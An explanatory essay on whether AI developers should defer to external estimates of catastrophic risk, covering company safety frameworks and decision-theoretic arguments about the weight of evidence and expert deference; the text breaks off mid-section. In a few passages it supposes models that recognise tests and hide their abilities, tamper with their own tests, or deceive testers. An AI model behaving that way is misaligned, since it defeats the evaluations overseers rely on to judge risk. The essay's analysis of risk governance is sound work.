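# Should AI developers defer to external estimates of catastrophic risk?

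## What the estimates are and what deferring to them would mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, judge for themselves how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk means the probability of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of human control over AI. Government institutes, testing organisations and forecasters also judge this risk, and their conclusions may differ from the companies'.

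Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in two weeks. Its staff have tested the model and rate the risk as acceptable, but a government institute has also tested it and rates the risk as too high. The developer must decide how much weight to give the institute's view against its own, and whether to launch anyway, wait, or add safeguards. One proposal is that the developer should rely on whichever estimate rests on more relevant evidence, and that this will often be the external one. To judge this proposal, it helps to know what each side estimated, since they may not have estimated the same thing.

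### The forms an estimate takes

An internal estimate is a developer's own judgement of the risk from its systems, and an external estimate is anyone else's. Either can be a probability, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack within a year. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, states that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. The document gives no such probabilities and sorts models into tiers by what they can do. Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, as reports that "quantify risk", although its written policy would also allow an overall assessment in words.

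With a capability threshold, by contrast, the developer describes in advance something dangerous that a model might be able to do, then tests the model and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had reached. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a claim about what Astra can do, and turning it into a claim about catastrophe would also require estimating how many attackers would get hold of the model, how well the safeguards would stop them and how much damage they would do. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic decided in February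 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Risk estimates can also be qualitative ratings, such as "low" or "acceptable". Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI decides before release whether a model's residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is acceptable. If it isn't, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds further safeguards. The word "acceptable" combines a probability, a severity and a view about which risks are worth taking, and an outsider can't easily separate them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. They noted that the thresholds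 often depend on words like "severe" with no measurable condition.

External estimates come from several sources. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models for dangerous abilities. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do similar work. Auditors and reviewers examine the developer's own evidence and reasoning. Forecasting panels collect probabilities from experts or from people with good forecasting records, usually about AI in general rather than one company's model. These sources differ a good deal in how much access they have to the models.

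### When two estimates really disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic define catastrophic harm differently, and OpenAI itself uses two definitions. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher and vaguer bar, the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

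An incident that kills thousands also kills more than 50, so the larger disaster can't be more likely than the smaller one. A developer that puts the chance of thousands of deaths at 0.1% and an institute that puts the chance of more than 50 deaths at 1% may therefore agree about the risk. They also need to use the same measure of risk. Anthropic distinguishes between the absolute risk its models pose and their marginal risk, which is lower because other companies' AI systems pose some of the same dangers anyway. If the institute reports the absolute risk and the developer reports the marginal risk, their numbers will differ even if they agree about the model.

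The time span matters just as much. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A risk of 0.2% a year comes to about 2% over ten years. If one party gives the annual figure and another gives the ten-year figure, someone who sees only the percentages would think the second party was ten times as worried as the first.

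Safeguards are probably the easiest assumption to miss. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then judges the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Both judgements can be right about the same model. If *f* is the probability that the safeguards fail, then

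P(harm) = *f* × P(harm if they fail) + (1 − *f*) × P(harm if they hold)

Suppose the chance of harm is 5% if the safeguards fail and close to zero if they hold. An evaluator who tests the unprotected model reports 5%. A developer who thinks the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing reports 0.5% for the protected model. These figures are compatible. But if the evaluator also examines the safeguards and gives them a 50% chance of failing, the evaluator reports 2.5% for the protected model, and the two disagree about how likely the safeguards are to fail.

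The developer and the institute should first agree on a single question, such as how likely it is that this model, released to the public with these safeguards, will contribute to an incident that kills more than 1,000 people within two years. If the developer answers 0.1% and the institute 2%, they have a real disagreement, and it makes sense to ask whether one should defer to the other.

### Four strengths of deference

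Deferring can mean several things. Suppose the developer has also said it won't launch a model if the answer to that question is above 1%.

The least the developer can do is *consider* the institute's estimate. The developer's staff read the report, reply to its points, and may still keep their original estimate of 0.1%. A promise to consider outside views is easy to keep, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether the developer kept it in good faith.

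It can also give the estimate *extra weight*. Here the developer treats the fact that competent people arrived at 2% as evidence in its own right, on top of whatever arguments they wrote down. One simple way to do this is a weighted average:

new estimate = *w* × external + (1 − *w*) × internal

If *w* is 0.5, the developer moves its estimate to 1.05% and holds the launch, but if *w* is 0.4, it moves its estimate to 0.86% and goes ahead. A small difference in how far the developer trusts the institute can therefore determine whether it launches, which is one reason why people can predict so little about what a company will do from a vague commitment to "take outside views seriously".

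If the developer *adopts* the estimate, *w* is 1, so the developer believes 2% even though its own tests suggested a different figure. If it is *bound* by the estimate, it has to act as though 2% were correct, whatever its staff believe. Only these two are deference in the strict sense of letting another's estimate replace one's own.

Being bound by an estimate is different from believing it, so these four do not lie on a single scale. A company can be sure that the institute is mistaken and still delay the launch because the law requires it, because it promised to, or because it thinks that a developer who overrules evaluators whenever it feels confident will eventually overrule them when it is wrong. It can also believe the institute and launch anyway. Anthropic openly leaves room for this. It commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms and to explaining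 whether the benefits justify those risks, and it allows that a decision to go ahead may rest partly on the dangers that competitors' systems already pose.

For the proposal about relevant evidence, this means that if outsiders do have better evidence, developers have a reason to believe what they believe. A rule about launches also needs a premise about how much risk is tolerable or who should have the power to decide.

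### What developers' own rules allow

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and across the group it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

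These scores are for written commitments, so they don't show how a company behaves when an evaluator brings bad news. They also compare those commitments with ones from industries that have had decades to write theirs. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind published new versions of their commitments in 2026.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group. The board may reverse the decision. OpenAI promises only to consider outside estimates that it has chosen to obtain. It works with third-party evaluators if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. The advisory group "may opt"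 to ask for independent expert opinion, which then forms one part of the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework, though two weeks later OpenAI was still using it to rate Astra.

Google DeepMind's position is broadly similar. The company published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. On its web page about the framework, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate" to help inform and guide its approach. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

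Anthropic goes furthest in giving outsiders a formal role, but still makes the final decision itself. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

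External reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions and publish their view of it, including the overall level of risk. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. But Anthropic only has to commission a review if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model can cross that threshold by being able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes this as a very high bar. The timing also limits what a reviewer can achieve. After the chief executive approves the report, Anthropic submits it to the board and the Trust, shares it with reviewers within a week of that submission, and asks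 for comments within 30 days. A reviewer's disagreement can therefore become public weeks after the decision, although Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future.

Anthropic wants reviewers' judgements to carry "significant weight" with the public and with its employees. This is close to giving them extra weight, except that the two people who make the decision are not obliged to adjust their judgement in response. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends much stronger deference, in which third parties would govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate. It will not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company stopped to add protections while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

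## The argument from the weight of evidence

The case for relying on the external estimate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer's estimate and the external estimate concern the same outcome.
2. Where two estimates of the same outcome differ, the developer should rely on the one that rests on more relevant evidence.
3. The external estimate rests on more relevant evidence.
4. So where the two estimates differ, the developer should rely on the external one.

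Relying on an estimate here means adopting it in place of one's own.

This is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published the argument about AI developers in this form, though some published arguments come close. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) argues that policy must not depend only on what developers report, partly because developers have reasons to misrepresent what they know. Its example is the tobacco industry, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. Governments needed outside research because the companies hid this evidence, but a developer already knows what it is hiding. The paper also argues that developers may fail to notice problems with their own systems, which bears more directly on whether they should defer to outside estimates.

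*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats external assessment as a way to check and stress-test what a developer has already found, which is a smaller role than the second premise gives it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, arguing that before they release a model, they should convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small. That demand would apply even if no outsider knew more than the developer, so it doesn't depend on the second or third premise.

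The first premise holds if both sides answer the same question about the same model, safeguards and time span. The second premise needs closer examination, starting with what it means for an estimate to rest on more evidence.

### Probability and weight

*The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguishes the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on how much relevant knowledge there is compared with how much relevant ignorance remains. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but Keynes thought it always adds weight. He admitted that, after much thought, he was unsure how important the idea was.

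Suppose that evaluators want to know how often a model can complete a dangerous hacking task. Before testing, they treat every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the model then succeeds *s* times in *n* attempts, the probability that it will succeed on the next attempt is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

One team sees a model succeed in none of 8 attempts and estimates its chance of success at 1/10, or 10%. Another sees 9 successes in 98 attempts and estimates 10/100, also 10%. Each team then sees the model succeed on one further attempt. The first team's estimate rises to 2/11, about 18%, while the second team's rises to 11/101, about 11%.

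The philosopher James M. Joyce connects weight with this kind of stability, or resilience, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). Weighty evidence concentrates belief on a narrow range of possible success rates, so a single new result can't move the estimate far. The first team should still think there is a 13% chance that the true success rate is above 20%, and a 37% chance that it is below 5%. For the second team, these figures are less than 1% and about 3%. If both teams had to decide today, and only the next attempt mattered, they should make the same decision. But the first team has much more to learn from another week of testing.

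A low probability estimate can rest on little evidence. Häggström recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, judged it very unlikely that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but added that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research. Both groups gave a reassuring answer and admitted that it might change.

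Keynes returned to this distinction in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (Runde, 1990) cites a footnote there in which Keynes explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable" and refers readers back to his chapter on weight.

Someone who sees only a percentage can't tell how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts split their confidence into three parts that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. It shows that two very different states of mind could produce a 25% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. One expert is 25% certain of extinction and 75% certain of survival, with no ignorance left. Another is 0.1% certain of extinction, 0.3% certain of survival and ignorant about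 the remaining 99.6%. For each expert, a quarter of the evidence they have points to extinction, so both may report 25%, though the second has almost no evidence either way.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how an estimate can change although nobody has learned anything about AI. His model has four barriers to extinction: AI might hit a technical limit, humanity might ban further research, powerful systems might turn out to have safe goals, or people might manage to detect and disable dangerous ones. If someone with no other information gives each barrier a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of extinction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi then splits the last barrier into two kinds of oversight, one of which depends on AI systems with safe goals and so can't work if those goals have already gone wrong. This raises the probability to about 9.4%.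 Adding a fifth barrier to the original model, for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of yet, lowers the 6.25% to 3.1%, or to 0.39% if that barrier turns out to contain four separate ones. An estimate that can vary by a factor of 24 depending on how someone divides up the possibilities has little weight, and it would be strange for a developer to drop a well-tested estimate in favour of it.

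Keynes's claim that relevant evidence always adds weight is also disputed. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* recounts Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal that someone knows less than they thought. An evaluator who has run 98 tests might discover that a software fault stopped the model from using its tools in 90 of them. This discovery is highly relevant, but it leaves the evaluator with a worse basis for any estimate. More data can also make an estimate less resilient. Before the first team sees its surprising success, it should expect the next result to move its estimate by about 1.6 percentage points on average. Afterwards, it should expect the following result to move it by about 2.5 points. Counting tests is therefore only a rough way to tell which of two estimates has more weight.

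### Other meanings of "weight of evidence"

The statistician I. J. Good used the phrase "weight of evidence" for something else. In his sense, the weight that a piece of evidence *E* gives to a hypothesis *H* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

*W* = log [ P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) ]

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A flag is eight times as probable if the model is dangerous, so it adds the base-10 logarithm of 8, or 0.90, to the weight in favour of danger. If the test doesn't flag the model, the ratio is 20% to 90%, and the weight falls by 0.65.

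Weight in Good's sense has a direction, so opposing evidence can cancel out. If one test gives a result eight times as probable for an unsafe model, and a second, independent test gives a result eight times as probable for a safe one, the total weight is zero. In Keynes's sense, both tests add weight. The second premise needs this sense. With Good's, the premise would favor whichever estimate the evidence had pushed further, so an alarming or reassuring estimate would win because it was extreme.

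Chemical and food regulators use "weight of evidence" in another sense, for a review in which assessors judge how relevant and reliable each line of evidence is before they reach an overall conclusion.

### Why more evidence is worth having

It isn't obvious why anyone should prefer the estimate with more evidence behind it. Keynes thought of a probability as a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected that nothing in this definition makes the probability based on more evidence a better guide to action. If the probability of a disaster is 1% on one body of evidence and 10% on a larger one, both figures can be correct.

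Good answered Ayer in 1967 by proving that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage with a proof from 1954, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* compares Good's argument with an earlier one by Hosiasson, a logician.

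The proof rests on the fact that anyone who has seen the evidence is still free to ignore it. Let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be the possible results of a test, and let EU(*a* | *E*ᵢ) be the expected utility of option *a* after result *E*ᵢ. Someone who looks can choose the best option for each result, and expects

Σ P(*E*ᵢ) × max EU(*a* | *E*ᵢ)

where the maximum is over the options. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one option for all the results, and expects at most

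max Σ P(*E*ᵢ) × EU(*a* | *E*ᵢ)

The first quantity can't be smaller than the second, because choosing the best option separately for each test result is at least as good as choosing one option for all of them. The two are equal when the same option is best for every result.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and withholding a safe one would cause a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 if the developer releases the model without further testing and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if it withholds the model, so it should withhold it.

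Now it can use the test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 80/170, or 47%, and the developer withholds it. The other 830 models include 20 dangerous ones. The chance that an unflagged model is dangerous is only 2.4%, and the developer releases it. Per model, the expected loss is

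0.02 × 100 + 0.09 × 5 = 2.45

The free test cuts the expected loss from 4.5 to 2.45. Given these losses, the developer should release a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 4.8%. If a weaker test flagged 50% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, an unflagged model would still have a 7.4% chance of being dangerous. The developer would then withhold every model whatever the result, so the test would not reduce its expected loss.

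This supports something close to the second premise. If the test is free, the developer should expect to do at least as well by letting it inform its estimate as by leaving it out. Graves extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, where people become more or less confident in what they have observed without being sure of it, as when an evaluator goes from 50% to 80% confident that a log shows a model tampering with its own test.

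### Where the second premise can fail

Good's theorem is about averages, so extra evidence can still be misleading in a particular case. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 models are dangerous but pass the test, and the developer's estimate for each of them falls from 10% to 2.4%. Another 90 are safe but flagged, so their estimate rises to 47%. The test therefore moves the estimate away from the truth for 110 models. The developer releases the 20 dangerous ones, which it would have withheld without the test, and disaster follows. This is no objection to relying on better evidence, because nobody can tell beforehand which cases will mislead. But the outcome alone doesn't show whether a developer was sensible to follow or ignore an institute's estimate.

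A more serious problem is that the theorem calculates the benefit from the developer's own assumptions. Suppose the developer believes that the test catches 80% of dangerous models when it really catches 40%. It will still release every model that passes, and the true expected loss is 0.06 × 100 + 0.09 × 5 = 6.45, which is worse than the 4.5 it would have faced without a test. This is a realistic worry. Häggström argues that tests don't work if models are clever enough to recognise them and pretend to be less capable, which would make a test miss the models that matter most. A wrong starting estimate can also increase the loss. If half of such models were dangerous and the developer still began from 10%, following the original test would give an expected loss of 10.25 per model, compared with 2.5 for withholding everything.

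When an external estimate draws on more tests, the extra evidence helps only if the people interpreting it understand roughly how good the tests are. This is harder to establish for catastrophes, where nobody has a long record to check against, than for a medical test that doctors have used on thousands of patients.

### When neither side has all the evidence

Good's theorem compares a person who has some evidence with the same person after they have learned more. The developer and the institute are in a different position, since each may know things the other doesn't. Keynes thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases. The clear case is where one party has all of the other's evidence and more. There may be no common unit for comparing an institute's 98 test runs with a developer's months of training records.

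*Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson, 2026) states two results, proved by the statistician David Blackwell in 1953, that make this more precise. If one experiment distinguishes everything that a second does, then acting on the first one's results is at least as good on average, whatever the decision and whatever probabilities someone starts with. If the first misses a distinction that the second makes, then the second is better for at least one decision and set of starting probabilities.

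Suppose the developer uses the test described above, while the institute has one that flags 99% of dangerous models but also 40% of safe ones. With the same losses for each error as before, the institute's test gives an expected loss of 0.001 × 100 + 0.36 × 5 = 1.9, which is lower than the developer's 2.45. But if withholding a safe model means a loss of 20 instead of 5, the expected loss is 7.3 with the institute's test and 3.8 with the developer's. So even when the tests stay the same, which one provides the better evidence depends on how bad it is to withhold a safe model, and a company that loses revenue from a delay may well judge that differently from an institute that doesn't. In this case, the two sides can't settle who has more evidence before they discuss the stakes, though the second premise suggests they could.

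One could reply that the word "relevant" already covers this, because evidence counts only so far as it bears on the decision. That saves the premise, but the developer would then need to know how bad each kind of mistake would be before it could tell which side has more relevant evidence, and this is often part of the disagreement.

### Vague probabilities and unclear evidence

Good's theorem also assumes that the person deciding has exact probabilities. A developer may only be able to say that the risk is between 0.1% and 5%. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, uses a puzzle about a coin to show what can go wrong when someone lacks exact probabilities.

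You know that Jack's coin is fair, and that Jack knows whether some claim *A* is true. You have no idea about *A*, so your probability for it covers the whole range between 0 and 1. Jack paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes whichever of "*A*" and "not *A*" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly one half. Then the coin lands with "*A*" facing up. It has landed heads if and only if *A* is true, so your probability of heads now has to match your probability of *A*, which covers the whole range. The same happens if the coin lands with "not *A*" up, so you knew before the toss that looking at the coin would widen your probability of heads from exactly one half to the whole range.

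Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $5 on average, so you should take it. After you look, some of the probabilities in your range favour the bet and others don't. A popular rule for vague probabilities forbids an option only if another is better on every probability in the range, so you may either bet or decline. Molinari shows that one way of extending this rule to a series of choices allows you to pay a small amount to avoid looking at the coin. Some other rules may even require you to pay.

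An external assessment could have a similar effect. A developer might have a fairly exact estimate, and an institute might then show that it depends on whether the model was hiding its abilities, which nobody has any idea how to judge. An honest developer may then have to give a wider range. But this failure is milder than it sounds. Molinari points out that under one version of the rule, it is always permissible to look at free evidence. A developer with vague probabilities would therefore have no duty to refuse the institute's report, though the argument that it must welcome the report might no longer hold.

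Weatherson discusses a different failure, which affects people who are unsure what their own evidence is. In the example, three situations are equally likely, and a bet pays 3 in the first, pays 9 in the second and loses 6 in the third. Declining pays nothing. Someone with no evidence about which situation they are in should always bet, for an average return of 2.

With the more detailed evidence, in the first situation they learn only that they are in the first or the third, and in the other two they learn exactly where they are. Betting looks bad when the first and third are the only possibilities, so they bet only in the second situation and get an average of 3. With the less detailed evidence, they learn nothing in the first situation, in the second they rule out only the first, and in the third they learn exactly where they are. They bet in the first two situations and decline in the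 third, for an average of 4. The more detailed evidence is therefore better than none but worse than the less detailed evidence.

This happens because the person doesn't notice their own ignorance. With the finer evidence, anyone in the third situation would know they were in it. So someone who can't tell whether they are in the first or the third could work out that they must be in the first, if they noticed that they couldn't tell. An evaluator could make the same mistake by failing to notice that an alarm which always sounds for dangerous models hasn't sounded. Ordinary doubt about whether a test works doesn't cause this problem, because an evaluator can include that doubt in the probabilities. Keeping a clear record of what each test found and failed to find makes the problem less likely.

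### What the costs of testing change

Good's theorem covers only free evidence, and AI evaluations are expensive. In the example, the test reduces the expected loss by 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05, so it is worth running only if the staff time, computing power and delay it requires amount to a loss smaller than that. This limits how much new evidence a developer should gather, but it gives no reason to ignore a report that an institute has already finished and handed over, because reading it takes almost no effort.

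The second premise is most convincing when the external party has the developer's evidence as well as its own, understands how reliable the tests are, and has a clear record of what they found. Even then, Good's theorem supports preferring the view that the developer would itself hold if it had all that evidence. An institute that started from different assumptions might reach a different estimate from the same evidence, so the developer would still need a reason to treat the institute's judgement as a substitute for the one it would reach itself.

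The requirement that one side have all of the other's evidence also makes the third premise harder to satisfy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) argues that there is "no substitute for internal model evaluation", because a company's own researchers know more about the model's design and have deeper access than an outsider would get through a standard API. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* identifies external assessors' depth of access as a central difficulty. An institute could run ten times as many tests as the developer and still lack the training records that explain the results.

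## When better evidence justifies deferring, and when it justifies combining estimates

Good's theorem supports full deference only if the institute has all of the developer's evidence and reasons well from it. If the developer knows something relevant that the institute doesn't, adopting the institute's estimate means ignoring that knowledge.

### More information and better judgement

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) points out that when you trust a weather forecaster, you defer both to her information, because she knows everything you know about the weather and more, and to her judgement, meaning how she forms opinions from that information. Philosophers often credit a similar distinction to Ned Hall. An adviser can deserve one kind of deference without the other. A drunk forecaster may have plenty of data but misread it, while a sober one may reason perfectly but not know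 that you have been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. If the sober forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, you should still rely on her judgement, but believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding.

Let P be your probabilities, P′ the forecaster's, and *X* whatever you know that she doesn't. If you defer to both her information and her judgement, then for any claim *H* about the weather

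P(*H* | she has P′) = P′(*H*)

and if you defer only to her judgement,

P(*H* | she has P′) = P′(*H* | *X*)

Elga calls an adviser an expert if you should adopt their estimate as it stands, and a guru if you should first ask what their estimate would be given the information that only you have. Suppose an institute puts the risk of catastrophe from a launch at 2%, but the developer knows from its training records, which the institute hasn't seen, that the model has learned to recognise tests. If the developer trusts the institute's judgement, it should ask what the institute's estimate would be given that fact. If the answer is 6%, the developer should adopt that estimate.

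A developer will usually know more about how it built a model, while an institute may know more about likely attackers or about other companies' models, so neither is likely to be an expert in Elga's sense. It is less clear who has the better judgement. The developer's staff understand the system well, but an evaluator who assesses many models may have had more practice at turning test results into risk estimates. The argument from the weight of evidence doesn't settle whose judgement is better, because it is only about information.

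Elga argues that when people have the same evidence and still disagree, you should give equal weight to the view of anyone you had considered equally good at judging the question. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and each of you becomes confident that a different horse won. If you could then be 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement alone would give you evidence that you were the better judge. After a long series of such races, you would be almost sure that you had the better record, without having checked a single result. Similarly, a developer that reads the same test logs as an institute and reaches a different conclusion can't treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the institute is careless.

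A developer can favour its own estimate if the circumstances give it reason to doubt an external one. Elga allows you to favour your own view over a friend's if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, or if the friend's answer is absurd, such as a $280 share of the bill for a modest dinner. A developer could likewise discount the estimate of an evaluator who had three days to read six months of logs.

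Equal weight is harder to apply when a disagreement is part of a much larger one. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most related issues, including whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of them, so she doesn't regard Beth as an equally good judge of abortion. If Ann sets all these issues aside, she has no settled opinion about how good a judge Beth is. Disputes about AI catastrophe are probably closer to this than to a disagreement about which horse won a race. Someone who doubts that models deceive their testers will read test logs differently from someone who believes it, and the two will also disagree about which experts are sensible. This gives developers and their critics an excuse to dismiss each other. They can still make progress on narrower questions, such as how often the model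 finished a task without help, where each has reason to respect the other's judgement.

### Experts who doubt themselves

The simplest rule for deferring to an expert, which philosophers call Reflection, is to match the expert's probability. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rule fails when experts aren't sure that they are the ones who deserve deference.

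Imagine that a developer wants to defer to whichever of two institutes is the better judge of cyber risk. Under this rule, if the developer assumes that the first institute is the better judge, it must adopt all of that institute's probabilities. But suppose the first institute is only 70% sure that it is the better judge. The developer would then have to be 70% sure of something it is assuming to be true, and so must be 100% sure of. The developer therefore can't follow the rule, even though an institute's doubt about whether it is the better judge is little reason to disregard its estimates.

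A popular repair, called New Reflection, is to match the probability the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule allows deference to some terrible advisers. In a version of their example, a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If the model is dangerous, the expert is 80% confident that it is safe, and if it is safe, the expert is 80% confident that it is dangerous. An expert who learned that they were the expert could work out the truth from their own probabilities, so the example satisfies New Reflection. But if each bet wins or loses one unit, anyone who bets on whichever outcome the expert thinks more likely loses one unit every time, while always betting on the same side breaks even on average.

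Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using the expert's probabilities instead of your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. You still judge for yourself how good or bad each outcome would be, so a developer could use an institute's probabilities without accepting its view of how much risk is tolerable.

They prove that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust. For any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. If a developer learns that an institute expects a model to cause at least ten deaths, the developer should expect at least ten too. The rule is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

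Trusting an expert about every yes-or-no claim isn't enough to justify letting the expert decide for you. In one of the paper's examples, an option gains 29 units in one situation, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. You give these situations probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26 units. You don't know exactly which probabilities the expert assigns, but the option looks profitable under all three possibilities, so the expert would choose it. You should therefore refuse to let the expert choose, even though you trust the expert's probability for every claim about which situation you are in. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to launch may trust an institute about whether an incident is likely but still have to ask whether to trust it about how large the damage would be.

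### Using a forecast without copying it

An expert can be worth following on a subject even though you shouldn't believe exactly what they believe, and this doesn't depend on the expert having any self-doubt. Imagine a forecaster whose record over 120 days looks like this:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
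| 25% | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| 0% | 14 | 0 | 0% |

It rained on 48 of the 120 days, so without a forecast you would put the chance of rain at 40%. If the forecaster gives a 75% chance, you should put it at 70%. But if you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, you should put it at exactly 75%, because it rained on 27 of the 36 days with such forecasts. She therefore passes the test of Total Trust for rain.

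Now suppose someone offers you a daily bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. If you ignore the forecasts, you never bet and make nothing. If you let the forecaster decide, she bets on 36 days, wins 27 times and loses 9 times, for a profit of $108. If you listen to her but correct her 75% forecasts to 70%, you bet only on the six days when she is certain, and make $168. You do better by letting her decide than by deciding without her, and you do best by hearing her forecast and then deciding yourself.

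For rain, you can use a table of past forecasts and outcomes to look up how much to correct a forecaster's estimate. A developer could correct an institute's estimates in the same way if it had a similar record for catastrophes, but it has none. If it lowers an institute's 2% to 0.5% because it believes that institutes exaggerate, it is guessing at the correction.

### Whether an authority's view should replace your own reasons

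*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) compares two views about how to treat an authority's judgement. The paper is about when people should trust AI systems, such as tools that diagnose disease, but the debate began with human authorities. On the replacement view, which Linda Zagzebski defends, you should replace your own reasons with the authority's judgement, while on the total evidence view you should add that judgement to your own reasons.

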